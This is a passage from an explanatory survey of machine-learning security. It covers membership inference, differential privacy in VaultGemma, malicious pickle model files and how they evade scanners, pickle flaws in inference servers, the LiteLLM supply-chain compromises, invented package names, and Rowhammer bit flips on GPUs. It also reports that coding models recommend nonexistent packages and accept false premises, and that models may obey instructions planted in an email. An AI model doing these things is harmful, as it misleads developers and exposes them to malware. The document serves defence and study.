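Another group claimed that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any match of five consecutive words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The group also prompted the models with detailed summaries of each excerpt and pooled 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper accepts that some matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Applying the same procedure to a book published after training would show how much of the 85–90% comes from chance and from the summaries.

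### Membership inference

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, which alone can reveal a patient's illness. Because models usually have a lower loss on their training records, the simplest attack classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold. But text that is easy to predict also has a low loss, so stronger attacks train reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that such attacks can succeed on pretrained language models but often require too much compute at full scale, and that larger models were not necessarily more vulnerable.

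To test a membership inference attack, researchers need members (data the model was trained on) and non-members that differ in nothing else. Many take members from before the end of training and non-members from afterwards. A program that looks for recent names and dates can then tell the two groups apart without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" methods can far outperform published attacks. *CheckMIABench* instead uses models whose developers released intermediate versions along with the training data. For a version saved halfway through training, the data it has already processed are members and the data still to come are non-members, and both come from the same distribution.

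A supposed non-member may also have a copy elsewhere in the training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) therefore search the whole training corpus for each non-member before using it. Cooper and colleagues separated their two groups of Wikipedia articles by date, so some of the difference they found could come from newer articles being harder to predict.

### Differential privacy

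Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of every set S of possible models only slightly:

P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, without it) + δ

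Here ε is the privacy parameter, and δ is a very small allowance for failure.

The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let S contain all the models for which an attack answers "member". The left-hand probability is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the right-hand one is its false-positive rate. Ignoring δ,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack can detect at most 2.7% of members. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, it would correctly identify at most about three of them and wrongly flag 99 others. With ε = 2 the limit is 7.4%, and with ε = 5 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the attack at this false-positive rate.

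The usual method changes each training step so that the algorithm calculates a separate gradient for every example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, sums them, and adds random noise to the total. Shortening limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed at all. Each step also uses a random selection of the data, which makes any one example's contribution harder to detect.

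### What privacy cost VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with a negligible δ. Each training step combined about 518,000 sequences, because the noise harms training less when spread over many examples. The researchers tested about a million training samples and found no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

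VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document. If a sequence occurs twice, the factor e² applies twice, and the limit on the true positive rate at 1% false positives rises from 7.4% to 55%. With three copies, the guarantee sets no limit at that rate. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though most sources contributed each document fewer than three times.

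| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as those trained without it roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, so privacy accounts for only part of its gap with Gemma 3.

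The large loss on general knowledge is consistent with the mathematics of VaultGemma's privacy guarantee. Suppose a person's birthday appears in only one training sequence. A model trained without that sequence would guess the date correctly about once in 365 attempts, so the guarantee limits VaultGemma's probability of a correct answer to 7.4/365, or 2%. The guarantee applies equally to a patient's diagnosis and to a harmless fact that appears only once. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that the average factual accuracy of text on scientific topics was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3.

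## Flaws in the software and hardware that run models

Poisoning, prompt injection and extraction all work even when the software around a model has no bugs. That software usually does have bugs, and a few kinds are specific to machine learning. Suppose the clinic replaces its two-parameter glucose formula with a neural network from the internet. It downloads a model file, opens it with a library, installs a server program to answer requests, and runs everything on a graphics processor (GPU), and an attacker can exploit each of these steps.

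### Model files that run code

A file for the clinic's old formula would only need to store two numbers, 0.03 and −4.2. But many model files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, some of which fetch a function by name and call it. The function runs as soon as someone loads the file. It may only create an array of parameters, but it could also delete files or send passwords to an attacker.

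Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) write in *ShadowPickle* that pickle is still the most popular format for pretrained models. They cite two searches of Hugging Face, a site that hosts over 2.5 million models. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, and the other found 14 among 12,793. Neither count includes files the detectors missed.

Most scanners read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it names with a list. A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function not yet on it, and Python's public packages contain a great many such functions. A list of permitted functions is stricter, but it checks only names, and a permitted name does not guarantee that the expected code will run. Other scanners load the file in an isolated environment and monitor what it does. This takes more computing, and a malicious file may do nothing suspicious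 during the test. The most effective of Pradhan and colleagues' attacks had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. It also bypassed the restricted loader that is on by default in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, and a data-only format such as safetensors avoids this. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, and some models come with separate Python files that the user has to run. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model, because the backdoor is stored in the numbers. Converting an untrusted pickle file to safetensors usually means loading it first,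 so it is safer to convert it on an isolated machine.

### Copied code in inference servers

An inference server loads a model and answers users' requests. Large models run on several machines at once, and the server's processes send each other Python objects over a network. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked these objects with pickle and that the connection required no authentication. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore send a message that ran code on the server when unpacked, with access to the model, users' prompts and any passwords stored there.

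Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the same flaw through several other servers. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers borrowed from both for Max Server.

| Server | Repair |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
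| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | Kept pickle but added a check on the sender |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None |

Nvidia's check requires each message to carry a code calculated from its contents and a secret key. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who obtains it can still run code. Switching to a data format removes that possibility.

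Oligo Security also found thousands of connections of this type open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in production, but not every connection indicates a vulnerable server, because other programs use the same messaging library safely. Restricting the connections to a private network would have protected even unpatched servers from outsiders.

### The LiteLLM compromises

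An attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package can compromise its users' systems without finding a flaw in each one. In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, an open-source package. It connects programs to more than a hundred language models, so the machines that run it tend to hold keys to several AI services.

In March 2026, attackers obtained a publishing token for LiteLLM through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy, and released versions that stole credentials. These were downloaded over 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, blocked them, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM then moved to a new release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes each version, which its *Security Update* (2026) describes as having isolated environments and stronger security checks.

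LiteLLM acknowledges that on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM noticed at the time and removed the file containing the key, but did not revoke the key. In October the attacker used it to enter an internal tool for running AI agents, and took a token there that gave control of all the company's code repositories.

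A valid signature did not protect users in this case, because it shows only that a package came from the project's pipeline. The security company Wiz, which Martin cites, counted about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

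Users have two simple defences. A lock file records the exact version and fingerprint of every package, which prevents a new release from being installed unnoticed. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March had no such restriction and fetched the newest release. A cooldown is a setting that blocks any release younger than a set age, such as three days. It would have blocked both malicious releases, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception, and it relies on somebody else finding the malware in the meantime.

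### Packages that do not exist

Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name, upload malware under it, and wait for a developer to follow the recommendation.

In April 2026, Churilov put about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In a 2024 study with the same requests, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

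Attackers have made little use of this so far. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Some of the other registrations may belong to researchers or defenders, who also reserve such names. But the models also recommended at least 23 names from which the registries had already removed malware.

All five models had 104 invented package names in common, so someone who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name. For example, programmers install scikit-learn but write "sklearn" in their code.

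A user can also introduce the false package name, and models often accept it, as they do other false premises. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models accepted a request for help with a nonexistent JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names as the model writes them. A check against the registry can stop a model from recommending a package that does not exist, but a name passes once an attacker has registered it. Checking a package's age, author and number of users before installing it would catch more.

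### One bit in graphics memory

Even with sound software, a model's parameters can change while it runs. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. Rapidly reading one row many times makes charge leak from nearby rows, which can flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or back. Attacks that use this effect are called Rowhammer. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when a cloud service lets customers take turns on one GPU.

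Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They produced eight bit flips in the four memory banks they attacked, then used some of them against five image classifiers. They made 50 attempts on each classifier, hitting a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. One flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, from 80.26% to 0.08%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 categories.

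The damage depends on which bit flips. These models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. For ordinary values,

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The clinic's weight of 0.03 has e = 9 and m = 942. In binary, 9 is 01001. If the first of these bits flips, the exponent becomes 11001, or 25, and the weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The table shows the effect for a patient with a glucose level of 100 mg/dL.

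| Bit that flips | Weight | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03000 | 23% |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.03001 | 23% |
| Seventh-lowest bit of the fraction | 0.03098 | 25% |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1,966 | 100% |

Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous. The product of that weight and its input is then far larger than the other terms in the sum, and the distorted result passes to later layers. By contrast, in Lin and colleagues' experiment, flips in the fraction bits never lowered ResNet50's accuracy below 80.24% in 50 attempts.

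Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each block of data that let the GPU repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. In 2025 this was a reasonable tradeoff for stopping the attack, and Nvidia recommended using ECC.

ECC no longer gives enough protection. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, hammered the same model of card more intensively and caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 in the earlier experiment. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. When the GPU detects two, it stops all work until someone resets it. This happened about once an hour on the A6000 with ECC on. With three, the GPU may "correct" the block to a wrong value without warning. The researchers also took full control of the host computer with ECC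 on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports this result for four models of card, but the researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider of the other three did not let them turn it on.

A complete fix requires new hardware. Until then, Nvidia advises combining error-correcting code (ECC) memory with limits on which parts of the host's memory the GPU can access, according to the research computing network OSG (2026). Operators can also assign customers who do not trust each other to separate GPUs.

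### Numbers, patches and learned weaknesses

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and agree on a date for publication. Lin and colleagues informed Nvidia of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and published on 25 August. An authorised organisation, often the maker, normally gives the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list that also contains EchoLeak. The entry lists the affected versions, and a separate score from 0 to 10 rates the flaw's severity. Operators check whether they have an affected version installed and, if so, update it. A typical notice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026), lists the affected versions of Nvidia's Triton Inference Server and tells users to apply the updates.

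The system for numbering and scoring flaws has gaps even for ordinary ones. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, and an operator who repairs only critical flaws would fix it under the higher score but not the lower. The remaining flaws in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVE number when Oligo Security described them, so a program that searches for known numbers would have missed them. GPUThor has no number either, and a driver update alone does not fix it.

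This system works much less well for weaknesses that a model has learned. The flaw in Llama Stack was in one function, and replacing pickle removed it. A tendency to invent package names or to obey text in an email is spread across billions of parameters. Retraining can make the behaviour rarer, but it may also change unrelated answers, and no test can show that the behaviour is gone for every input.

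It is also difficult to state which versions are affected. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through an alias that the company can point to any model, and some of the service's replies were labeled with a different model's name. A fine-tuned copy of a model may have the same weakness under another name.

There was no single maker to notify about the 104 shared package names. Churilov reported an earlier version of the list to PyPI and to Socket, a security company, but found no suitable channel at npm, the JavaScript registry, whose security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. A registry can block a name for users of every model at once, which no model developer can do, but PyPI replied that 41 of the names on the list were still open to registration.
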